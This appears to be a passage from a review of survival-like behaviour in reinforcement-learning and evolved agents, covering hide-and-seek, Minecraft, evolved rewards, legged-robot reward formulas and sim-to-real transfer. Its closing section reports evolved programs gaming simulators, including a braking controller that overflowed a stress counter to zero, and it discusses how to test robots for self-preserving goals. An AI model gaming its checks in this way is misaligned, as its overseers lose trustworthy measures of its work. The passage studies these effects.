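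A simple reward could lead to elaborate behaviour because each team's discoveries changed the task for the other. Baker and colleagues also trained comparison agents that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes much less when novelty was measured over everything they could observe.

Nothing in the game can kill a hider, so the shelters are not self-protection. Every game lasts 240 steps, and a hider that a seeker has spotted stays in play and can score again once its team is out of sight. The hiders are rewarded directly for staying hidden, so only the building is instrumental. The seekers had nothing to protect and were just as inventive with the ramps.

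The building skill was also hard to reuse. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek networks further on each of five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. Their earlier experience helped slightly on three of them. One of the other two was to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, which seems similar to the fort building the networks had already learned. On this task, the experienced network reached the same score as one that started from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly. The researchers suspect that the networks could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene more easily than what they had learned to do in it.

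### A hoarder that starves

Minecraft is an open-ended building game in which players gather materials, get hungry, face monsters at night and can die. A small student project used it to test whether an agent would learn to survive as a means to another goal. The students started with an existing network of about half a billion parameters. It had learned to play by imitating people in videos and had then practised obtaining a diamond pickaxe. The students trained it further with rewards only for items: 1 point for common things such as dirt, 5 for materials such as coal, and 25 for rare ones. The agent earned nothing for eating, sheltering or avoiding injury.

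The agent became good at collecting items, but it never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept starving or being killed by monsters. It had an instrumental reason to survive, since living longer would have let it collect more items. The students attribute the failure to the starting network, which had no skills for managing food or building shelters, and to its earlier training, which had narrowed the range of things it tried. To discover the value of food by chance, such an agent would have to find some, eat it, and then live long enough for the meal to help it collect more items.

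Discounting may have contributed. Night falls in Minecraft about 13,000 ticks after the day begins. If an agent acts at every tick and γ is 0.999, an item it will miss that far in the future counts for about two millionths as much as an item it can pick up now. Even an agent that maximised this return perfectly would have little reason in the morning to prepare for the night. For a danger this distant, the argument for instrumental survival needs a γ closer to 1.

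In another experiment, the students did reward survival. The agent received 0.0002 points for each step it was alive, 2 for each new area it discovered and 100 for a new type of landscape. It lost 300 points for dying and 2 for each unit of damage. The students also started 70 per cent of the runs at night, because an agent that dies in the dark and restarts in daylight gets too little practice at night, which is harder. This agent learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls while exploring, and it adjusted its behaviour to the time of day. The reward for being alive was probably too small to matter much, since it would take 1.5 million steps to equal the penalty for a single death. The agent more likely learned caution from the penalties for damage and death.

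The contrast between the two agents is suggestive, but the second agent also had exploration rewards and a different mix of starting times, and the students did little systematic evaluation. They conclude that some complex behaviours effectively can't be learned through standard reinforcement learning alone. A single failure, with a starting network poorly suited to the task, can't support a claim that broad.

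The students also tried to teach the network to make an iron sword in five stages, with little success. It either repeated its earlier behaviour or wandered at random. They took this as a sign of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. But an agent that almost never reaches the rewarded steps gets almost no signal to change, and the training method also penalized departures from the network's earlier behaviour. Varying the strength of that penalty did not help, but it would not have made the rewards easier to find either. To show that the network was pursuing an objective, the students would have needed evidence of how it chose its actions, such as whether it found another way to reach the same goal when something blocked the usual one.

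The sword experiment also shows how easily a survival incentive can go wrong. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 for dying. Based on these penalties alone, an agent that is making no progress would do better to die early if the discount factor γ is above 0.998, because the step penalties can then add up to more than the penalty for dying.

### Selection with no reward at all

A population can acquire survival behaviour even if its members never learn anything. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated worlds in which agents must gather water, energy and "biomass" to live and reproduce. Each agent's small neural network stays the same throughout its life. An agent with enough resources can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its parent's with random noise added to the parameters. Agents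 quickly lose health when they run short of a vital resource, can attack each other in some experiments, and eventually die of old age. The first networks have random parameters, unlike the language models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which forage without an explicit survival objective but have already learned from human writing.

The worlds are grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The largest start with 32,768 agents, and their populations then rise and fall. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, shows a world with 10,000 agents. Others held more than 60,000.

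One set of experiments used a beach with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that strayed inland often failed to find their way back and died of thirst, leaving their biomass where they fell. Since the total biomass was fixed, the sea gradually ran out of it. In one typical run on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at around 185,000. By then, any agent able to walk inland, eat and return to the water would have found a large store of food.

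Such agents hardly ever evolved without a sense of direction. When Bejjani and colleagues added a compass, some lineages began to commute between the water and the land, a behaviour the researchers call mining. They counted mining as begun once the biomass on land had fallen by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensor four times, for up to two million steps.

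| Cells per side | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

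Because four runs is a small sample, Bejjani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 192 runs at two of the sizes. Populations in the 512-cell worlds died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate in the 128-cell worlds and began mining at about six times the rate. The compass reduced the extinction rate by a similar factor and made mining about 35 times as likely to begin at any given time.

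World size seems to matter largely because a larger world holds more agents. The larger of these two worlds starts with 16 times as many, so a useful mutation is more likely to appear and the population is less likely to die out by bad luck. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, tells John that a large population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on".

The shape of the land also mattered. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four runs on both the island and the isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four along a channel. On the island and the isthmus, an agent that keeps walking due east or due west always reaches water. This simple rule suits the networks because they have no memory.

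In an ocean world where agents could attack each other, Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells. Sighted agents moved less and ate more, and their populations on the 512-cell grid averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents. They attacked about a third as often but made about 0.75 kills per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they gathered in dense clusters where an attack was almost certain to hit.

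None of these agents receives a reward, but the researchers still decided what an agent must do to survive and reproduce. Mining helps with both, since the agent needs biomass for its offspring and has to return to the water alive. But selection does not protect the population. Each agent that strayed inland was following a network that had worked well enough for its parents, and together these agents deprived the sea of resources.

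### Reward functions that evolve

Evolution and reinforcement learning can also work together, with evolution shaping the reward and each agent learning from it during its life. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates this with disc-shaped agents that push themselves around a flat arena and eat by touching food. Each meal adds one unit of energy, while living and moving use energy. An agent with little energy is more likely to die at any moment and less likely to have a child, and the risk of death also grows with age.

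An agent's reward at each step is

r = w(food) × meals eaten + 0.01 × w(action) × force of movement.

A child inherits the two weights from its parent with small random changes, and they stay fixed for life. It inherits no skills, so its policy network starts with random parameters and has to learn to obtain whatever the weights reward. An agent can't learn caution by dying and trying again, as the hopper does, because everything it has learned disappears when it dies. The reward doesn't include energy, health or death, so any concern for survival has to come from the choice of weights.

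The weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the food weights were positive in all five runs, and most were above 4. Nobody had specified that food should be rewarding, but lineages in which it was rewarding left more descendants.

The action weights were less predictable. In three runs they became slightly negative, which discourages wasted effort, much as fatigue does. In the other two they became strongly positive, so the agents were rewarded for moving vigorously even though this used up energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this gets newborns moving before they have found their first meal. An agent with an action weight of 1 that pushes with a force of 50 receives half a point per step. Agents in this world ate about once every 1,000 steps, so it would receive about 500 points for moving between meals and at most 10 for the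 meal itself. Food adds very little to such an agent's reward, yet its lineage survives because an agent that keeps moving runs into plenty of food.

Evolution also left some harmful rewards in place. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that reduced an agent's energy, the reward weight for eating it became positive in most runs. The weights for food that was merely poor ranged from negative to positive. They conclude that evolution tightly constrains the most important reward, the one for normal food, while less important rewards can drift. Selection acts only on the results of an agent's behaviour, so a positive reward for eating poison can persist as long as the agent eats enough other food.

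The pressure has to be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that the population dies out. In a smaller arena with denser food, agents lived for about 121,000 steps on average, compared with 6,300 in the standard one, and their weights changed little. In the standard arena, doubling the basic cost of living wiped out nine populations in ten, so Kanagawa and Doya had to choose settings under which the population would last. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the action weights were mostly negative in all five runs, perhaps because agents had to learn where to go and could no longer rely on finding food by chance.

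In a later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that evolved alongside the prey and let the reward depend on what an agent saw. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which the researchers interpret as a form of fear, and it was stronger when the predators were better hunters. In some cases, however, the prey evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey. Stationary pitfalls that injured agents without killing them produced no fear. Kanagawa and Doya take this as a sign that active hunters were important to the evolution of fear, though the pitfalls differed from the predators in lethality as well as movement.

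## What does learned locomotion show?

The survival behaviour described so far occurred only in simulation. Legged robots let us study it in the real world, because a policy that keeps a simulated body on its feet can also run on a real one. Researchers in this field often publish their reward formulas, so we can work out how much reward a robot would lose by falling during training.

### Obstacle courses and a very small alive bonus

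In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind trained three simulated bodies to travel along obstacle courses. One was a two-legged "planar walker" that had six motorised joints and could not move sideways. The others were a four-legged body with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with 21. A program built a new course for each episode out of hurdles, gaps, rough ground, walls to walk around, and platforms to jump onto or crouch under. Locomotion research had come to rely on carefully tuned rewards, and the team wanted to see whether varied surroundings could partly replace that tuning. They therefore rewarded mainly forward speed on every course.

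The humanoid's reward at each step was

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005s² − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02,

where v is its forward speed in metres per second, s its horizontal speed in any direction, y its distance from the centre of the track, and ‖u‖² the sum of the squared control signals to its joints. The final 0.02 is an alive bonus. An episode ended when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet or, in another version, within 1.1 metres of the ground.

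According to Heess and colleagues, the bonus and the early ending encourage the humanoid not to fall. But at 1 metre per second, it earns about 1 point per step for speed and only 0.02 for staying up. Leaving aside the effort penalty, the bonus is about 2 per cent of the reward it would lose by falling, compared with about a quarter for a hopper that reaches its reward threshold. Once the humanoid can run, its incentive to stay up is almost entirely instrumental. The bonus matters more at the start, when there is no speed to reward, although a control effort of ‖u‖² = 1 is enough to cancel it.

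The planar walker learned to jump over gaps, clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself and crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around. The reward has no term for jumping, crouching or turning. The same reward explains why the walker leaps over both gaps and hurdles, since each keeps it from earning more reward for moving forward, so its leap over a gap need not come from a fear of falling in.

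The designers still gave the walker a lot of help. It received the height of the ground at 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. Its reward included up to half a point for an upright torso, and it lost 10 points whenever the torso was less than 0.3 metres above the feet. Heess and colleagues also split the policy into one part for the body and another for the terrain, which made learning much faster. Courses whose hurdles grew gradually taller worked better than courses that mixed tall and short ones, since a walker early in training almost never clears a tall hurdle by accident.

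Training on hurdles also made some policies more robust to slippery ground, rubble, slopes and altered motor strength than training on flat ground did. Training the humanoid gave less consistent results. Runs with identical settings produced very different gaits, and the results were sensitive to factors such as the rule for ending an episode. Heess and colleagues did not claim that a varied environment would be enough by itself.

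### A standard training run

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) helped set the pattern for later work. In it, a four-legged robot called ANYmal has to follow commands for speed and direction over uneven ground.

Every 0.02 seconds, the policy receives the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of the joints, its previous action and the current command. It also receives 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It then outputs a target position for each joint. A simple controller turns these targets into torques, pulling each joint towards its target much as a damped spring would. The simulator then moves the body, and the program computes the reward.

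The largest part of the reward is for following the command. It accumulates at a rate of

exp(−e²/0.25) points per second,

where e is the difference between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity. A perfect match earns 1 point per second, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.37. Turning at the commanded rate earns up to another 0.5. Other terms penalise vertical motion, rolling and pitching, large torques, jerky movements and collisions, and one term rewards longer steps.

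A single graphics processor simulates 4,096 robots at once, all controlled by the same policy. After every 24 time steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy using the combined 98,304 steps from all the robots. It makes 1,500 of these updates in under 20 minutes. By then the robots have accumulated about 34 days of simulated walking, although each has contributed only 12 minutes.

The terrain is divided into levels of difficulty. As the level rises, steps get higher, from 5 to 20 centimetres, and slopes get steeper, from 0 to 25 degrees. A robot that walks off the edge of its eight-metre square moves up a level at the next reset, while one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down a level. Every ten seconds, the program also pushes each robot, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second forwards or backwards and by up to the same amount sideways.

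In simulation, the trained policy climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time. The real ANYmal robot walked up and down stairs with the same policy, but Rudin and colleagues limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second because the terrain map it built from laser scans was imperfect.

### What the robot loses by falling

ANYmal's reward contains no alive bonus and no penalty for falling. If its body touches the ground, the simulator resets it. The incentive to stay up comes mainly from the reward for following commands. Perfect tracking earns 0.03 points per step. At Rudin and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total of future rewards for a robot that keeps tracking perfectly is about 3, ignoring the smaller terms, and a fall reduces it to zero.

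Some of the penalties also discourage the motions that lead to a fall. A body that drops at 1 metre per second loses 4 points per second, more than twice what it would gain from perfect tracking. The collision penalty is much smaller. Scraping a knee along the ground for a whole second subtracts a thousandth of a point.

The simulator also resets robots that are still walking after 20 seconds. During training, a second network called the critic estimates the future reward from each state. When a robot runs out of time, the algorithm adds the critic's estimate to its reward, as if the walk had continued. After a crash it adds nothing, and this is the only difference between a death and a time-out, because the simulator resets the robot the same way in both cases. Adding the estimate after time-outs raised the total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent.

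More recent humanoid training often explicitly rewards staying up. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier set-ups often had more than 20. It keeps an alive bonus and penalties for tilting the torso, and ends the episode if any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to last longer, which makes it easier to discover how to walk. This probably also keeps penalties from outweighing rewards at the start, when the robot could otherwise improve its return by falling early.

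Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.97 worked well for simple walking, and *FastDSAC*, another humanoid project, uses the same value. At 0.97, the reckless gait from the earlier example would need only about 1.6 times the careful gait's reward per step to match it, compared with 2.7 times at 0.99. If the controller acts 50 times a second, as ANYmal's does, a point that arrives two seconds from now counts for about 0.05 of a point now. This short horizon is enough for balance, which depends on fractions of a second, but not for much planning.

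### Football, and winning without standing up

In the obstacle courses, falling was nearly the same as failing. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, partly separated the two by adding a win condition. In simulation, they trained a humanoid 51 centimetres tall, with 20 motorised joints, to play one-against-one football on a 5-by-4-metre pitch. The policy transferred to real robots without further training, while a camera system tracked the ball and the players.

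Haarnoja and colleagues first trained two skills. One network learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately, in episodes that ended if the agent fell. Another learned to get up by matching poses from an existing scripted routine. A single network then learned to imitate both skills and later improved on them by playing against earlier copies of itself.

In these matches, a fall no longer ended the episode. A player on the ground lost 0.5 points per step, at 40 steps per second, and received no positive rewards. A goal was worth 1,000 points, but only if the scorer was upright, so a diving shot that left the player on the ground would have earned nothing. With the discount factor of 0.99, a player that never got up would lose about 50 points in present value, which is about what a guaranteed goal 7.5 seconds away is worth.

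Haarnoja and colleagues trained agents without the two prepared skills. When the agents were rewarded only for scoring and penalized only for conceding, they never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the full reward, which included a penalty for being on the ground, the agents learned to get up but then stood still, despite the rewards for moving. An alive bonus can cause the same problem. The two versions differed in several reward terms, so they don't isolate the effect of the ground penalty. But they do show that rewarding a robot for winning doesn't necessarily make it stay on its feet if it can score from the ground.

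With the prepared skills, the final policy worked well on the real robot. The table compares it with the scripted controllers available for that robot.

| Measure | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (rad/s) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed from a standing kick (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

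In another test, the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It got up and kicked the ball in all 50 real trials and scored in 29, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The robot's speed made it less stable. It fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, while the scripted controller, which the researchers had tuned to stay upright, completed ten in a row. The numbers are again small, but they fit the reward, which deducts about 20 points for each second on the ground and gives 1,000 for a goal.

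Early policies also damaged the robot. They made it lean forward to walk faster, which often caused the real robot to fall, and their hard steps and kicks broke gears in its knees. Haarnoja and colleagues added a reward for keeping the torso upright and a penalty for high forces on the knees. The simulated agent had no gears that could break, so the designers had to notice the danger and penalize it themselves.

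### A marathon and faster humanoids

The outstanding endurance result is a four-legged robot's marathon, described in *RAIBO2* by Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2025). The robot covered 42.195 kilometres in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge, averaging about 2.7 metres per second. The course included 286 metres of elevation and slopes of up to 18.4 degrees. The robot used 1,280 watt-hours, from which the researchers calculate a range of 67 kilometres on a full battery of 2,016 watt-hours. Its cost of transport, the energy used per metre divided by the robot's weight, was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a human.

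Much of this efficiency came from light legs, suitable motors and low-loss circuits. The learned policy also helped by walking in a way that uses less energy. Its reward has three groups of terms, for following commands, walking style and saving energy. The energy terms penalise motor current and the speed of a foot just before it lands.

These penalties reward economical walking in general, even though making a battery last for more than four hours sounds much closer to survival than catching one's balance. They apply at every step and are the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty, so they give the robot no added incentive to slow down or turn back when its charge runs low.

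Humanoids have advanced quickly as well. Radosavovic and colleagues had a full-sized humanoid walking outdoors by 2024, using a policy trained in simulation. Seo and colleagues then cut the training time for walking to 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, even with the simulated robot being shoved as often as every one to three seconds. They deployed policies on two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. With longer training on four larger processors, the G1 also learned to follow recorded human movements, including a dance of more than two minutes. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that a G1 walked backwards under joystick control, and that it squatted, carried something and squatted again, all with no further training after simulation. These demonstrations show that the skills work on real hardware, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than the football robot's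 counted trials.

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole field and describes training in simulation as a widely used way to produce both walking and recovery from falls. Legged robots now inspect offshore oil and gas platforms, mines and nuclear facilities, and some deliver parcels with the help of human operators. According to the review, algorithms that reuse old experience have not yet proven effective for legged locomotion. That judgement already looks dated, because Seo and colleagues and *FastDSAC* both used such algorithms on real humanoids.

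Frey and colleagues also explain that such robots use a fast controller to decide, 50 to 200 times per second, where to put the feet and how to balance, while slower modules interpret the scene and plan a route. The policies in this section belong to the fast layer. RAIBO2's policy received a velocity command, and a person used a joystick to give the *FastDSAC* robot its velocity command. If a robot of this type kept away from a cliff or went back to its charger, that would normally be because of the slower modules or a human operator. The footballer is an exception, since one network chose both where to go and how to move.

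Engineers can't guarantee much even about a legged robot's balance. Frey and colleagues report a substantial gap between what legged robots can do in practice and what anyone can formally prove to be safe. This is partly because it is hard to define a safe state when the robot's sensors show only part of its situation.

### From balance to survival

When somebody shoves one of these robots, it may stagger, take two quick steps and recover. Its training explains this more simply than a desire to save itself would, even if the robot looks like a creature with that desire. ANYmal's policy, for example, went through roughly 300,000 shoves in simulation, and the algorithm strengthened whatever joint movements kept the reward coming afterwards. Similar movements work on the real body. The recovery therefore shows robust control, learned under a penalty for falling, and a survival-like goal in the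 thin sense. It gives no reason to think that the robot represents its own continued operation, since a policy with no such representation could recover in the same way.

The football robot would have had trouble learning to keep itself running, because its observations covered its joints, its motion, the direction of gravity and the state of the game, but not battery charge, heat or wear. Yet its behaviour was very sensitive to battery charge, which limited it to five to ten minutes of play. Its hip joints also worked loose, and it needed regular maintenance.

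Even with a battery gauge, the agent would have had practically no incentive to save energy for later in the match. At 40 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, training multiplies a reward five minutes in the future by about 10⁻⁵².

The critic comes closer to representing the end of operation. Rudin and colleagues point out that it can predict resets caused by failure, so its estimate should drop as a fall approaches. But the critic is used only in training, and the real ANYmal runs just the policy. The policy may have learned a similar estimate, or it may just connect certain combinations of tilt and speed with certain steps. We can't tell which by watching the robot recover from a shove.

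An animal's balance reflexes help keep it alive without representing survival, so one could object that this standard is too strict. But the animal also has hunger, pain and fatigue to deal with other threats. The walking robot has only the reflexes and relies on people to charge it and replace its gears.

Better evidence would come from situations in which staying upright and staying in operation require different actions. Engineers could, for example, give a robot a reading of its battery charge and let the power fail with no other warning when the charge reaches zero. A policy that only balances would stand until the power failed and then collapse from full height, whereas one that had learned to protect its continued operation might first sit down or walk to a charger. This behavior would be informative only if nobody had rewarded sitting down or recharging at low charge, since otherwise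 it would be just another trained response. The evidence would be stronger if the robot also found another route when its way to the charger was blocked, and took suitable precautions against an overheating motor or a loose joint.

Haarnoja and colleagues ran tests of roughly this kind for the goal of winning. When a motionless opponent had the ball, the robot first moved between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. When the opponent was elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. When the opponent stood in its path, it walked around every time and scored in nine of ten trials. Its movements changed with the situation but still served the same result. The robot had met many arrangements of ball and players during training, so these tests don't show that it would pursue winning in a completely new situation. None of the locomotion studies described here includes similar tests of whether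 a robot pursues its own continued operation.

A robot that passed such tests might still rely on many separate reflexes that happen to work well together. To rule this out, researchers would have to look inside the network for a signal that predicts shutdown from any cause, then alter that signal and see whether the robot's precautions change.

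## Why does behaviour learned in simulation fail on real machines?

The walking and football policies worked on real robots, but engineers first had to deal with falls and broken gears that had not been a problem in simulation. A policy learns which actions work under the simulator's version of physics. If an action moves a real robot slightly differently, the policy chooses its next action from a slightly different position, and these differences can add up until the robot is in situations that never occurred in training.

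Roboticists knew about this problem long before deep learning. In 1992, Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots were almost certain to fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quoted his warning and tested it in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995).

### A small robot and three levels of noise

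Their robot was the Khepera, a wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the real robot and bred small neural networks in it with an evolutionary algorithm, which copies and mutates the best candidates. Some networks had to avoid obstacles, and others had to drive towards a lamp. The researchers ran the simulator with no random noise in the sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, then loaded the resulting networks into the real Khepera and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

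| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These averages are each based on the researchers' own impressions of five networks, so they are only suggestive. The individual failures are more informative. One network that evolved without noise circled the arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees. It could not detect objects on one side, but this did no harm in simulation because the exact turns kept it on the same safe route. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it left the route and hit things.

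Too much noise in the simulator caused a different failure. One light-seeking network had two sensors, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too low to drive it forwards. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations often pushed both readings high enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

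Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple cases if the noise was about right. They also pointed out that the Khepera, with its very accurate wheel motors, was probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

### Where simulated and real machines differ

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the causes of the gap between simulation and reality into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a similar account for two-legged robots and treats numerical errors as a separate cause.

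**Dynamics and contact.** A walking robot balances through the forces at its feet, which are hard to simulate. Some simulators treat the ground as perfectly rigid, which captures the sudden change from gripping to slipping but takes a lot of computation. Others treat each contact as a spring with a damper, which is more stable but can exaggerate impacts or absorb too much energy. Simulating soft ground also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train on hard, flat surfaces. According to Bao and colleagues, the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass.

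A simulator can supply exact joint angles and speeds, while a real robot has to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) describes this problem on the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs about $300. The policies had learned to use the speed and effort of each joint, but the robot's servos, which are motors with built-in position control, report both as roughly zero. Calculating speed from successive position readings instead gave noise of about 3.2 radians per second. In tests with noise added to all the joint readings together, levels above about 0.2 spoiled the gait more than removing the readings entirely. That threshold is only a rough guide for speed alone, but the noise in the calculated speeds was about 16 times higher.

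**Actuation and delay.** A command to one of these servos takes effect after 76 milliseconds. The robot's gait repeats about 2.8 times a second, so its legs lag behind the policy's commands by roughly a fifth of a cycle, and a step that would have prevented a fall can come too late. Weddington and colleagues included the delay in training, but the real servos still behaved differently from the simulated ones, and their behaviour varied from joint to joint. The standard motor model mispredicted joint angles by 0.1 to 1.8 radians.

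To get the robot to walk, the researchers halved the policy's rate to 25 decisions per second, smoothed its commands, and gave it predicted joint angles instead of measured ones. Only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs came from real sensors. The robot moved in every direction they commanded, and the policy still used its motion sensor to adjust the gait for balance. But these changes removed the quick corrections the policy made in simulation and left mainly a steady rhythm. A robot probably needs those corrections most when somebody pushes it.

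Better motors respond in under 5 milliseconds, but their torque is still limited. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, and at a steady speed the torque it can produce is proportional to the difference between the two. If the opposing voltage is 60 per cent of a full battery's, a 10 per cent drop in battery voltage removes a quarter of the available torque. Bao and colleagues explain that simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, which encourages policies to move too aggressively. The real motor's shortfall is worst in fast movements, such as a quick step to prevent a fall.

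**Numerical solvers.** A simulator advances time in small jumps, and this introduces errors even if every mass and friction value is right. The simplest method, Euler's, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each jump. For a weight on a frictionless spring, it multiplies the energy at every jump by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the jump in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. The real energy would stay constant. With jumps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once a second gains 48 per cent more energy in one second. One that swings five times a second ends up with about 12,000 times the energy it started with.

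*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. His simulator used Euler's method to calculate motion, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The twitching produced numerical errors that gave them extra energy, driving them through the water at speeds no real body could reach this way. Shorter time steps and more accurate methods reduce these errors but make training slower.

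**System design.** The software around a policy can also differ between simulation and the real robot. Many real robots have a safety routine that gradually stops them if the communication link fails for too long. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators almost never include this routine, so a lost connection can make a robot freeze or move jerkily in ways that were absent from its policy's training.

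### How small errors add up

A standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far the value of a policy can differ between two worlds. Suppose the worlds have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, but differ slightly in what happens after each action. Let e be the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any outcome of a single step, a measure called total variation. The difference in value is then at most

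γe / (1 − γ)².

With a discount factor of 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. If e is 0.001, the policy's value can differ by at most 9.9 points. If e is 0.01, the limit is 99 points, which allows almost any result.

To derive the formula, let Δ be the largest difference in value from any starting state. On each step, the two worlds send the agent to different states with a probability of at most e. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ) above another, so this adds at most e/(1 − γ) to the difference. If the agent reaches the same state in both worlds, the remaining difference is at most Δ. Everything after the current step counts γ times as much, so

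Δ ≤ γ(e/(1 − γ) + Δ),

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. It appears twice because an error can occur at any of those steps, and each error can affect about 100 steps of later reward. At γ = 0.9, an e of 0.001 allows a difference of only 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 0.9 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent at γ = 0.99.

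Rare falls come close to the worst case under the lemma. Suppose a gait earns 1 point per step and never causes a fall in simulation, but causes a fall once every thousand steps on average on the real machine. By the same formula as for the careful gait, its value is 100 in simulation and about 91.0 in reality. The loss of 9.0 is nearly the maximum of 9.9. If the real robot falls on one step in a hundred, the loss is about 49.7, half the maximum for that rate.

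Most errors do less harm because the robot can recover from them. If the gait causes a slip on one step in a thousand, and the robot loses 10 points per slip before it recovers, the total loss is only about 1 point. A policy that keeps measuring the robot's posture can also correct many errors before they build up.

Total variation is also a harsh measure for robots. If a simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly 10.0 centimetres and it always lands at 10.1, the predicted and actual outcomes don't overlap. That makes e equal to 1 and the bound useless, even if the extra millimetre is harmless. The lemma explains how errors can compound, but engineers can't use it to predict whether a particular robot will walk.

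### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma holds for any given policy, but training selects policies with high returns in the simulator, which favours those that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 gaits would each score 50 points on the real machine, and their simulated scores differ from this by random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest simulated score will be about 66 points on average, and the extra 16 are entirely error. A search through more gaits would typically pick one with a larger error.

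Sims's swimmers are one of 32 cases that Lehman and colleagues collected by asking researchers for stories of digital evolution that had surprised them. In another, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out. The repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate quickly across the ground without any useful movement of their own.

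A program can score well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator, as happened in a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt. He tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it partly on how little stress it put on the plane and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores evolved almost immediately. They braked with so much force that the number became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. Braking that hard would have been about the worst possible solution on a real ship.

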